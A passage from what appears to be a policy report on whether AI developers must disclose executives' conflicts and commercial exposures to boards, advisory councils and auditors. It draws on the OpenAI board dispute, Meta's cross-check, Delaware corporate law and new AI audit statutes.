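The directors found out by chance. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked Adam D'Angelo, a director who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts with OpenAI's own investors. He couldn't have answered fully, so he emailed the board and some executives. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund, according to Toner's 2025 deposition, which Heath quotes at length.

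Toner first questioned whether the arrangement was fair to OpenAI's investors, since OpenAI was helping companies whose gains might never reach those investors. Her second concern was that Altman sat on the board as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. Rules OpenAI had announced in 2019 allowed only directors without a financial stake in its commercial arm to vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

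Altman responded at the trial that he had never received any money from the fund. He had been its general partner, the person legally in charge of it, only temporarily and for tax reasons. He was the only executive with no OpenAI equity, and he said that putting anyone else in the role would have had "adverse tax consequences" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He gave up the fund in 2024.

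Even if Altman is right that his financial exposure was small or zero, he should have told the directors about it. The overseer should judge whether a stake is harmless, and she can't do that if the executive decides it is and doesn't mention it. One paragraph explaining the tax problem would probably have settled the matter in 2021.

D'Angelo had his own conflict, which got much more attention from management. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board suggesting that D'Angelo leave because Quora had a product, Poe, that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already discussed conflicts and ruled out only ties to companies that trained their own advanced language models, which Quora did not do. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside the company.

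Toner came to believe that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to challenge D'Angelo's seat because he had become a more active overseer. They may instead have disliked having a director who sold access to a rival's models. Either way, the company had a rule about directors' conflicts that it could use against D'Angelo, while the directors had to rely on dinner conversation to discover Altman's conflicts.

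### Executives' stakes that the board did know about

Altman had invested in the fusion company Helion, and Brockman also had a financial interest in it, when OpenAI considered buying its power. In this case, according to Wang, Zilis testified that the board knew about those interests and that neither man voted on the deal. Zilis was still uneasy because Helion hadn't shown that it could produce fusion power at scale, and she called the proposal a "major bet on a speculative technology".

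That is roughly how disclosure should work. Zilis knew that the people who favoured the deal stood to gain from it, so she could give their enthusiasm less weight. The disclosure didn't stop OpenAI from signing an agreement with Helion in 2024, but no disclosure rule could guarantee that a deal would be blocked.

The weaker point was how much Altman could do while recused. Recusal normally means staying out of a decision because of a personal interest. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports his testimony that in late 2022 he had asked the board to explore working with Helion, and that he had vouched for it as a good deal. GeekWire reported that when Musk's lawyer asked what his recusal covered, he said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He owned about a third of Helion and chaired its board until March 2026, while spending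 what he agreed was "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power.

An executive who stays out of the final vote can therefore still propose a deal and praise it to the people who will vote. The same could happen with a safety decision. A chief executive with a stake in a data-centre supplier might spend a week telling committee members that pausing a training run is unnecessary, then leave the room when they vote on the pause. The committee would need to know about his stake before he began making that case.

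Court filings put values on Altman's stakes at the end of 2025. He had about $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing, and only $3.2 million in Cerebras. Forbes estimated his fortune at $4 billion, which would make Helion about two fifths of it and Cerebras less than a thousandth. A list of company names without amounts would not have shown this difference.

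Even a list of the companies involved can be hard to compile. In his deposition, Altman said he couldn't give a complete list of his investments in companies that did business with OpenAI, and that OpenAI's "conflicts committee keeps track of all this". He said OpenAI had "not yet done business with Helion", although the two companies had signed their agreement the year before. At the trial, he said OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that the agreement gave it the opportunity to do so later.

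Both statements can be true if "doing business" means paying for something. But a promise from OpenAI to consider buying Helion's power could raise Helion's value well before it generates any electricity. The House Oversight Committee raised this kind of concern in a May 8, 2026 letter asking Altman for documents about potential conflicts. A disclosure form that covered only companies OpenAI had already paid would have left out Altman's biggest outside holding.

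Altman's dealings with Reddit raised the opposite problem, since the board knew about his stake and wanted him involved. His shares had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024. He testified that a $200 million data deal had grown out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said other people were in the room and the board approved the final terms. Directors sometimes have a good reason to let a conflicted executive negotiate, and if they know about the conflict, they can at least send someone with him.

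The largest stakes were in OpenAI itself. Brockman testified that his was worth nearly $30 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who sat on the board and helped to fire Altman, had about $4 billion in vested shares at the time. Within days Sutskever reversed himself and signed a letter asking for Altman's return because, he said, he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. That would also have wiped out his shares, but he had known about them when he voted to fire Altman. A large stake is a reason to examine someone's advice more carefully but, as his case shows, it isn't enough to predict what the advice will be.

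### The firing, the review and the verdict

The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days.

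OpenAI's directors did not explain Altman's firing well. Altman said they refused to give him details, and Murati testified that their process wasn't transparent and couldn't be trusted. The directors had complained about getting too little information, but they gave their own staff almost none, so it was hard for anyone at OpenAI to tell whether the firing was about safety, money or a personal quarrel.

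OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary the company published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

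This can be reconciled with McCauley's list, half of which concerned safety reviews, if the directors worried mainly about whether Altman was telling them the truth about the reviews and didn't believe the models were dangerous. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI did not publish the evidence behind the summary. Zilis testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened concerned her "more than anything else".

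Altman said at the trial that his conflicts were "fully disclosed" and that he had recused himself as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. But he joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak from experience about the events that led to the firing.

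On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI won the case, but the verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled the board. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and even a timely suit would have been about breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. No court has ruled on whether the directors should have known who owned the Startup Fund, or whether Altman's recusals went far enough. The witnesses gave conflicting sworn testimony, but neither side disputes its plainest facts, such as Altman's ownership of the fund.

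### Meta's Oversight Board and cross-check

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, but the company can reject its policy advice. In January 2021 the company, then called Facebook, asked the board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump. It did not mention cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before moderators could remove them. Facebook disclosed the programme only after the board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. It later told the board that cross-check affected only a "small number of decisions".

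In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on leaked documents, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The following month, the board publicly complained that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". Facebook admitted that its reference to a small number of decisions could be misleading, agreed to share documents, and asked the board for a full opinion on the programme.

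Until then, the information the board lacked had been about how moderation worked. The commercial side emerged when its members could study cross-check in detail. Their December 2022 opinion concluded that the programme seemed designed more directly to serve business concerns than to protect human rights, the purpose Meta had stated. Cross-check gave some users extra protection because they were commercially important to Meta.

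One of the opinion's examples was the footballer Neymar, who in 2019 posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. More than 50 million people saw them before Meta took them down. Meta would normally have disabled an account for this, but it left his in place. In December 2021, it announced a deal for him to stream video games on Facebook. The deal explains why the board wanted to know which protected users were also business partners, though it came two years after the post and so does not prove that Meta spared him for business reasons.

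Meta defended cross-check as a way to avoid wrongly deleting important posts, a real problem for a company that moderates so much content. It accepted 11 of the board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. But it refused to label the protected accounts publicly, so users still can't tell which accounts get extra review.

This case matters for AI developers because the board's right to ask questions did not protect it. It asked a sensible question and received a misleading answer. Getting results took a leak, followed by a public complaint from a board whose credibility Meta had spent a great deal of money to establish.

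### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police. For more than a year it consulted its AI ethics board, an advisory body, about letting police use a drone armed with a Taser. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small trial. Its members understood that Axon might run one anyway, so they also discussed what safeguards it would need.

On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had been considering a limited police trial but had never reviewed a plan to put armed drones in schools. Axon told the board shortly before the announcement, and its members pleaded with the company to hold back.

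Nine of the 12 members resigned. Smith paused the project within days. He said he had wanted to start a public discussion and regretted that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Others had also criticised the plan heavily, so the resignations may not have been decisive.

Axon heard the board's advice on the police trial and rejected it, as it was entitled to do. On the school plan, the members lacked time and a description of the product. The commercial motive was obvious without a sales forecast, since schools would have been a large new market. The members objected because of what the drones might do to people. Seeing Axon's revenue projections in May probably wouldn't have changed the vote or the resignations.

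### OpenAI's Expert Council and adult mode

The dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode looks similar. OpenAI did tell its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI about the planned feature itself, and the council objected unanimously. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI kept working on adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the company planned to allow erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video. According to the same article, OpenAI defended its system for guessing users' ages, saying that it performed to industry standards and could never be completely foolproof. In early March 2026 the company postponed the launch to focus on other products but said adult mode was still coming, The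 Decoder reported. Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature with no release date.

The published reports do not establish what the council knew about expected revenue or the lawsuits against OpenAI, including whether anyone showed it a forecast or a lawyer's estimate of what another death might cost the company. Its members almost certainly knew the general picture. Altman had suggested publicly that erotic content would help growth, and the member who mentioned suicides knew about the kind of harm that families were suing over.

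It is also unclear whether OpenAI told the council how often its system mistook minors for adults. For a group worried about children, that error rate was probably more useful than any revenue forecast, because the members predicted that minors would get in and could have used it to estimate how many.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave a panel of outsiders unusually good access to its commercial arrangements. Its health division was building Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of kidney failure. Streams used the records of about 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, and many people were alarmed that a Google company had them. In 2016 DeepMind appointed the panel, whose unpaid members were called Independent Reviewers, to scrutinise the division and publish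 a report every year. They could question staff, see documents and pay for outside audits.

The reviewers used this access to examine DeepMind's business arrangements as well as its technology. In their second report, in June 2018, they examined its contracts with hospitals and warned that the company could gain too much power over the market. Streams used an open technical standard, which should have let hospitals add other companies' apps easily. The reviewers were concerned that the contracts could undo this advantage by making those apps get patient data through DeepMind's own system. A panel that had seen only the software might well have praised the open standard and missed the problem with the contracts.

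The reviewers also asked what DeepMind expected to earn from this work, since the Royal Free was paying little or nothing for Streams. They thought the public would remain suspicious until the company explained its business model. They also urged DeepMind to make the health division's separation from Google's parent company, Alphabet, harder to reverse.

Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. The company said the reviewers had been set up to oversee a British organisation and were unlikely to suit a global one. It also said hospitals would still control their patients' data. The explanation is reasonable but limited. The reviewers had worried about exactly this move, and they had no power to delay it or to insist on a successor panel.

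Letting the reviewers read its contracts does not appear to have harmed DeepMind commercially. But these contracts were easy to share, because the customers were public hospitals and DeepMind had already published redacted versions of some of the agreements. A bank that buys an AI model, or a cloud company that finances one, would probably object more strongly to showing its terms to a panel of unpaid outsiders.

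## Does the law require AI developers to tell them?

Members of an expert council can insist only on what the company has promised them. DeepMind's reviewers could read its contracts because the company chose to let them. By contrast, company law forbids executives to hide certain interests from directors. Outside auditors of AI companies will gain a limited right to documents in 2028, but only in Illinois.

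### What executives may not hide from directors

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their executives owe to their boards. Directors and officers are *fiduciaries*, people who must put the company's interests ahead of their own. A fiduciary with a substantial personal stake in a decision must disclose that stake to the directors making the decision.

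The Delaware Supreme Court's *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989) concerned an auction for control of Macmillan, a publishing company. The bidders were the businessman Robert Maxwell and KKR, an investment firm that Macmillan's managers favoured. Macmillan's chief executive, Edward Evans, secretly told KKR what Maxwell had bid. The board didn't know about the tip when it granted KKR an option to buy some of the company's assets, which ended the auction early. The court struck down the option.

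Evans and his colleagues had been shaping what the directors heard for more than a year. They had planned a restructuring that would give them majority control of half the company, and the board formed a special committee to evaluate it. Evans picked the members. The committee then hired the investment bank Lazard to advise it, without knowing that Lazard had already spent over 500 hours working on the plan with management. One outside director testified that knowing this would have given him "serious doubts" about the bank's independence. A safety committee that relies on an outside evaluator would likewise want to know how many hours the evaluator had spent with the product team.

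Macmillan's managers had also given the board a false picture of an earlier bidder. The trial judge wrote that their account, "even if honestly believed", had served to propagandize the board. Managers who brief a safety committee could likewise mislead it in good faith, for example by describing a cautious evaluator as eccentric.

A second case is closer to the problem at AI companies, because the directors knew about the conflict but not how large it had become. *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in June 2020, arose from the merger of two consulting and insurance firms, Towers Watson and Willis. John Haley, the chief executive of Towers, led its negotiations. His directors knew that he would run the combined company and that a bigger company would pay him more.

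In September 2015, while some Towers stockholders were campaigning against the merger, an investor that owned about 10 percent of Willis showed Haley a pay proposal. Under it, he could earn more than $140 million over his first three years in the new job, compared with at most about $24 million in long-term share awards over his last three years at Towers. According to the stockholders who later sued, he did not tell the Towers board about the proposal. He then agreed with the same investor to raise a special dividend for Towers stockholders from $4.87 to $10 a share, which the plaintiffs alleged was the lowest amount he thought would win the stockholder vote.

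The trial court dismissed the suit because the directors already expected Haley to get a raise and the proposal wasn't binding. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the stockholders had plausibly alleged that he had a material interest in the merger, that he had concealed it from the board, and that a reasonable director would have considered it significant. Even a non-binding proposal could deepen his conflict enough that he had to disclose the proposal. The chair of the Towers compensation committee had testified that he would have wanted to know about it.

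Sherry (2020), in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged*, reported that one justice dissented, arguing that the details added nothing material to what the board knew. The majority's view seems more convincing, since a director who expects a negotiator to get a normal raise would probably supervise that negotiator less closely than one who has heard about $140 million. But the court ruled only on whether the case could continue and did not find that Haley had sacrificed his stockholders' interests.

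The decision suggests that a list of an executive's investments is not enough if the directors can't tell how much he stands to gain. If a new power contract would triple the value of Altman's stake in Helion, OpenAI's directors need to know that as well as the fact that he owns the stake. The court also asks whether an interest would be likely to affect the particular person who holds it. Altman's small stake in Cerebras probably wouldn't count for much under that test, but his stake in Helion almost certainly would.

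A board may let a conflicted executive negotiate if the directors know about the conflict and supervise the executive. If the executive deceives them, their own honesty may not protect the deal. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Opinions on Fraud on the Board* (2021) explains that a stockholder's suit over the sale of a company can go forward if a single conflicted fiduciary deceived the entire board.

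This law protects stockholders. The stockholders in both cases complained about the price of a company, and someone harmed by an unsafe model could not bring the same claim. The law helps safety oversight when an executive hides something that happens to threaten both stockholders and the public.

### What a committee must know before its approval counts

Executives also have a practical reason to disclose conflicts, because disclosure can protect their deals from lawsuits. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law covers transactions between a company and one of its directors or officers, or another business in which he has an interest. According to Mondaq's *Drafting of Corporate and M&A Documents*, such a deal can qualify for protection in any of three ways:

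- The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.
- Stockholders who have no personal interest in it approve it after receiving the relevant information.
- Directors who have no personal interest in it approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts about the executive's interest.

Weil's *Delaware Enacts Conflict Transaction Safe Harbors and Curbs Stockholder Inspection Rights* (2025) notes that those material facts include any part the executive played in starting, negotiating or approving the deal. A director who joined OpenAI's board later and knew only that Altman owned Helion shares and hadn't voted on the agreement would be missing the important fact that Altman had promoted it. The amendments took effect in March 2025 but also cover earlier transactions, except in court cases pending by February 17 of that year, according to Harvard Law School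 Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). They could therefore apply to the 2024 Helion agreement.

The requirements are stricter when a controlling stockholder has the conflict. If the company relies on a committee's approval, the committee needs at least two disinterested directors, and every member must know the material facts, according to National Law Review. The committee must also have the power to negotiate and reject the deal, so one that could only comment would not be enough.

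For companies listed on a stock exchange, which now include Anthropic, the amendments also made it harder to challenge the directors who give the approval. Courts presume that a director who meets the exchange's test of independence is disinterested, even if the person with the conflict nominated that director. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption, according to Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026). Those facts would be hard to find if they were in the company's unpublished contracts.

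Section 144 rewards disclosure but doesn't require it. A company can skip committee approval and argue in court that the deal was fair. But directors who ask to see a contract before approving a conflicted deal have some leverage, because their approval gives much weaker legal protection if managers keep them uninformed.

### Why a model release usually falls outside

Section 144 normally doesn't apply when OpenAI releases a model, because the release isn't a deal with Altman or one of his companies. It could apply to a contract to buy the electricity that runs the model.

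These rules are also poorly suited to conflicts created by an executive's shares in the developer itself. Morris Nichols' *2025 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law in a Nutshell* explains that under section 144, a disinterested director must have no material interest in the transaction "different from stockholders generally". If a fast release raises Anthropic's share price, Dario Amodei's shares gain value along with everybody else's. That shared interest is reassuring to a court protecting stockholders, but it is one of the largest conflicts in the company for someone deciding whether the model is safe.

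Most of the exposures in the developer's contracts aren't personal conflicts. If Anthropic owes a bank a penalty for each week of delay, a manager who tries to avoid the penalty is doing what company law ordinarily expects and has no private interest to disclose. OpenAI may be different, because its directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. A lawyer could argue that the directors therefore need to know about a hidden payment to the company, but that argument appears to be untested.

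Directors have a better argument for disclosure when managers ask them to approve a release. As the Delaware Supreme Court noted in the Haley case, directors must inform themselves of all material information before making a business decision, and they can't do so if fellow directors or advisers withhold it. An executive who knows about a $200 million penalty and conceals it from a board voting on whether to delay the release might breach his duty even if he gains nothing personally.

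This helps only if the decision reaches the board. The decision to launch ChatGPT never did, and a release decision at Anthropic might not. If managers are allowed to decide on their own, the directors don't need the information for a vote, although they can still ask questions as part of their general oversight.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an additional difficulty in getting information because it belongs to the Foundation's board. An executive who sits only on the company's board owes his duties to the company, so the committee may have to rely on the memorandum with California to get information from him. People who sit on both boards have less excuse for withholding it. In *Weinberger v. UOP*, an older case that the Haley decision discusses, two directors of a subsidiary used its data to write a study for its parent company, which was planning to buy out the other stockholders.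 They didn't show the study to their fellow directors, and the court found that they had violated their duty of candour. If people on both of OpenAI's boards studied what a delay would cost and kept the result from the committee, a court might see a resemblance to *Weinberger*, though it would be considering a safety decision instead of the price of a merger.

### Auditors and evaluators

A company's financial auditor can demand explanations from its managers, but AI auditors have only begun to get similar rights. The main AI-specific rules differ in what they require of developers and when they apply.

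| Rule | Timing | What it requires about exposures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No outside audit, so no disclosure to an auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No outside audit, so no disclosure to an auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits start in January 2028 | Access to whatever the auditor reasonably needs |
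| California SB 813 | State must set criteria by January 2028 | Rules on the reviewer's independence only |
| California AB 1405 | Registration starts in January 2029 | Rules on the auditor's independence |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025 | Access for evaluators to models and technical information |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing that an auditor could enforce |

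SB 53 and the RAISE Act generally require developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the compulsory independent audit Illinois's most notable addition to this model.

The European code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but the access it describes is for testing, and an evaluator could have all of that access without learning about a delivery deadline. The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, provides for outside auditors but has no legal force, so an auditor who wanted to see a contract would have to rely on the company to keep its word.

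The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to creating a right to information. It applies to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the act's rules on the framework. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for that work. The act doesn't mention commercial contracts, so the auditor's right to see one depends on what is being checked.

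Suppose a developer's framework promises eight weeks of testing before a release, but managers stop after five because the developer would otherwise owe a bank a penalty. The auditor must report any material deviation from the act's requirements and explain the reason for it. She can hardly explain the reason without seeing the bank's contract, so she has a strong claim to see it. If managers complete all eight weeks but pressure the testers to play down a worrying result, her claim is weaker, because the developer may have followed every step it promised. She could still argue that she needs the contract to assess the developer's internal controls, which her report must also cover.

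Even if a claim is strong, it may come too late, because the audit is annual and the auditor may not see the contract until months after customers have the model. The act also defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks. An audit under the act would therefore not have covered the dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode.

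Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. The act's list of punishable acts doesn't include refusing to show an auditor a document, although the attorney general could argue that an audit done without the document doesn't meet the law's requirements.

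Two other provisions could help auditors more. One bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and it isn't limited to public statements. A manager who knew about the bank's penalty but told an auditor that testing had ended early for purely technical reasons might break this rule. The manager could probably still say nothing about the penalty if the auditor didn't ask.

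The act also penalizes a developer for failing to comply with its own framework. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that it would tell safety reviewers about material exposures before they made a recommendation, breaking that promise would be a violation, and the state could enforce the promise even though the act itself doesn't require the disclosure. The act lets a developer that worries about secrecy make the auditor read the contract on the developer's premises without taking notes.

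The act is more explicit about the auditor's own conflicts. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The act also requires developers to tell a state agency who owns them. Private companies must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent, but publicly traded ones need to name only owners of 50 percent or more. The act doesn't give the auditor this list, which wouldn't include suppliers or customers anyway.

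California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether these organizations manage their own conflicts and stay free of the developer's control. They can accept fees at market rates, but the fees can't depend on their findings. Developers don't have to hire one, and the law doesn't require those that do to disclose their contracts or lawsuits.

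SB 813 could create a new conflict of interest. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. OpenAI, which faces dozens of such suits, might want a favourable audit partly to show to a jury. A reviewer would want to know which pending cases her report might affect, but the law doesn't require the developer to tell her.

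The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers, and an auditor must decline an audit if she has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence. This rule is broader than the Illinois ban and could apply to an auditor who owns shares in a developer's chip supplier, though she would need to see the supplier's contracts to apply the rule correctly.

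More audit laws are likely. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If legislators copy California's two laws, auditors will disclose their own interests to the state but still know little about the developer's.

### Advisers who depend on a contract or goodwill

An outside adviser's right to information depends more on her legal position than on her title. Paul Christiano can expect his fellow directors at the OpenAI Foundation to be candid with him, but as an observer on the company's board he can insist only on seeing what the company has agreed to show him. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors of Anthropic either, so their right to information depends on their agreement with the company.

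The members of OpenAI's well-being council have no published agreement of this kind. The company's executives don't owe council members the duties they owe directors, and none of the American AI laws gives an advisory council a right to documents. Ordinary contract law generally lets a company stay silent about facts it hasn't promised to disclose. It offers more protection against lies, but a company can mislead a council by leaving out facts, without saying anything false.

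A council member could ask for a disclosure clause before she joined. Enforcing it would be difficult, because she would lose no money if OpenAI broke it and so could expect little in damages. A court might order the company to hand over the documents, but perhaps not until after the release. She would be better off with a clause that let her withhold her advice or say publicly that the company had refused to answer, since she could do either immediately.

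An outside adviser also has less protection than an employee if she reports a serious danger. The Illinois act bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report serious dangers to the authorities. It does not cover outside advisers, whom the company could drop from the council.

A developer can lawfully ask a council or an evaluator whether to postpone a model without mentioning a contract that penalizes it for each week of delay, unless it has promised to disclose such things. Withholding that information would be legally risky if the advisers were directors voting on the postponement. An auditor in Illinois might eventually find the contract, but no American AI law requires the developer to disclose it before the auditor gives an opinion on the release.

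## What must companies tell auditors, fund directors and pension trustees?

A British auditor can demand an explanation of almost any contract a company has signed, and a manager who lies in response can go to prison. American mutual fund directors and British pension trustees also have legal rights to information from companies whose interests may differ from those of the fund's investors or the pension scheme's members. These decades-old laws cover questions that the new AI laws mostly leave open, such as who must disclose information, when they must do it, and what happens if they don't.

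### What a British auditor can demand

*Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) allows an auditor to see a company's books, accounts and vouchers at any time, and to require whatever information or explanations she thinks necessary for the audit. This right is stronger than that of Anthropic's trustees, who can request only what is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, because the auditor decides what she needs.

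The company's officers and employees must answer the auditor's questions, as must its British subsidiaries, those subsidiaries' own staff and auditors, and anyone who holds the company's books. People who have left must still answer questions about the period when they were there, so a sales director can't avoid questions about a contract by resigning.

The section exempts legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's confidential advice, but not customers' secrets. An auditor could read the kind of bank contract that Anthropic might withhold from its trustees, although the act would apply only to Anthropic's British subsidiaries because the company is American. But the auditor would ask for the contract only if she needed it to check the accounts. A penalty for late delivery that nobody expects to pay might not appear in the accounts, and even $200 million is only about 1 percent of Anthropic's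 third-quarter revenue.

The right to ask doesn't help with facts the auditor has never heard of. Section 418, *Contents of directors' report*, as Parliament passed it, therefore requires the directors' annual report to state that, as far as each director knows, the auditor is aware of all the relevant information. Each director must also have taken all the steps he ought to have taken to find such information and make sure the auditor has it, so he can't honestly approve the statement if he deliberately avoided finding out. A director can go to prison for up to two years if he knows the statement is false, or doesn't care whether it is true, and makes no reasonable effort to stop the report's approval.

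Section 501, *Auditor's rights to information*, punishes lying much more severely than silence, which gives a manager with something to hide a reason to say nothing rather than lie. Knowingly or recklessly misleading an auditor on a material point can lead to two years in prison. The penalty for failing to answer without delay is a fine of up to £1,000, and it is a defence that the person couldn't reasonably have provided the information.

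The auditor can ask a court to order an answer. Her report offers a quicker remedy, because it must disclose any failure to get all the information she needs, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006). Lenders and shareholders read that report, so few managers would want it to include such a disclosure.

### The American ban on misleading auditors

American law focuses on what managers may not do to an auditor. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 303 prohibits a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from misleading or coercing an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading.

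The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote the detailed rule, Rule 13b2-2, and explained its choices in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003). The most important was to drop the need to prove an executive's purpose. He breaks the rule if he knew or should have known that his conduct could result in misleading accounts. The SEC gave the example of an officer who forces an auditor to skip a test because it might reveal the officer's theft from the company. He may not care whether the accounts mislead investors, but he should have known that skipping the test could leave errors in them.

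Outsiders can also break the rule, such as a supplier who sends the auditor a false confirmation at an executive's direction, or a lawyer who gives the auditor a misleading legal analysis. An attempt to mislead the auditor can break the rule even if it fails. The rule also applies outside the audit, for example while the company is negotiating to hire the auditor or when the auditor is deciding whether to withdraw an old report.

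The rule, reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation 13b-2*, also bars directors and officers from leaving out material facts if the omission would make what they have told an accountant misleading. It is less clear that they break the rule by staying silent on a subject nobody has raised. Some commenters on the SEC's draft wanted the rule to list providing inadequate or late information as improper conduct. The SEC replied that either could break the rule in some circumstances, but it put no examples of such conduct in the rule itself.

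Investors can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on the government. The SEC can order violators to stop, fine them, and ask a court to ban them from running public companies.

Anthropic's executives must now obey the SEC's rule against misleading auditors because the company is listed. An executive who lied to the company's financial auditor about a computing contract could face SEC enforcement if the lie could make the accounts materially misleading. Telling the same lie to a safety evaluator would not break the rule. The SEC also refused to extend the rule to lies told to a company's internal auditors, because Congress had meant to protect the independent audit.

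### The letter managers sign

Before an American auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts, she gets a representation letter from management, normally signed by the chief executive and the finance chief. They confirm that they have given her all the financial records and told her about any fraud they know of. The letter ordinarily covers possible violations of the law too, according to *AI 21*, an auditing interpretation from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditors of listed companies. The letter is a kind of *certification*, a signed statement by a named executive that he has disclosed everything material.

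If managers refuse to sign the representation letter, the auditor can't give the accounts a clean opinion and will ordinarily give no opinion or resign. Under PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* (2017), she must also consider whether she can still rely on other things they have told her. A listed company needs audited accounts, so its managers almost have to sign.

A dishonest manager will sign a false letter, so the letter probably has more effect on a careless manager, who has to ask his colleagues some questions before he signs and can't claim later that nobody asked him.

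*Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion piece from England's chartered accountants' institute, ICAEW, criticises the model letter in the British auditing standard as out of date and too general. It argues that the letter should address the specific problems that inspectors keep finding in audits. That seems right, because a manager who confirms that he has provided "all relevant information" could honestly forget a clause in one of 400 contracts. If the letter had him confirm that no contract penalises the company for delay, he would have to get somebody to check.

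### What the lawyers' letter leaves out

An auditor also needs to know what lawsuits might cost the company. Under PCAOB's *AS 2505*, management is responsible for finding and evaluating legal claims. Managers list the claims and ask the company's outside lawyers to write to the auditor about them. If a lawyer refuses to provide this information, the auditor may again be unable to give a clean opinion.

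Lawyers have a good reason to be guarded in these letters. Sharing legal advice with an auditor can cost the company its right to keep that advice from the people suing it, a risk that *Toeing the Line* (2017) traces through a series of court cases. In the mid-1970s, the American Bar Association and the accounting profession agreed on what lawyers would write. *The ABA Statement on Audit Responses* (2020) and FMG Law's *Beware the belief your response to auditor is a colossal waste* describe the main limits:

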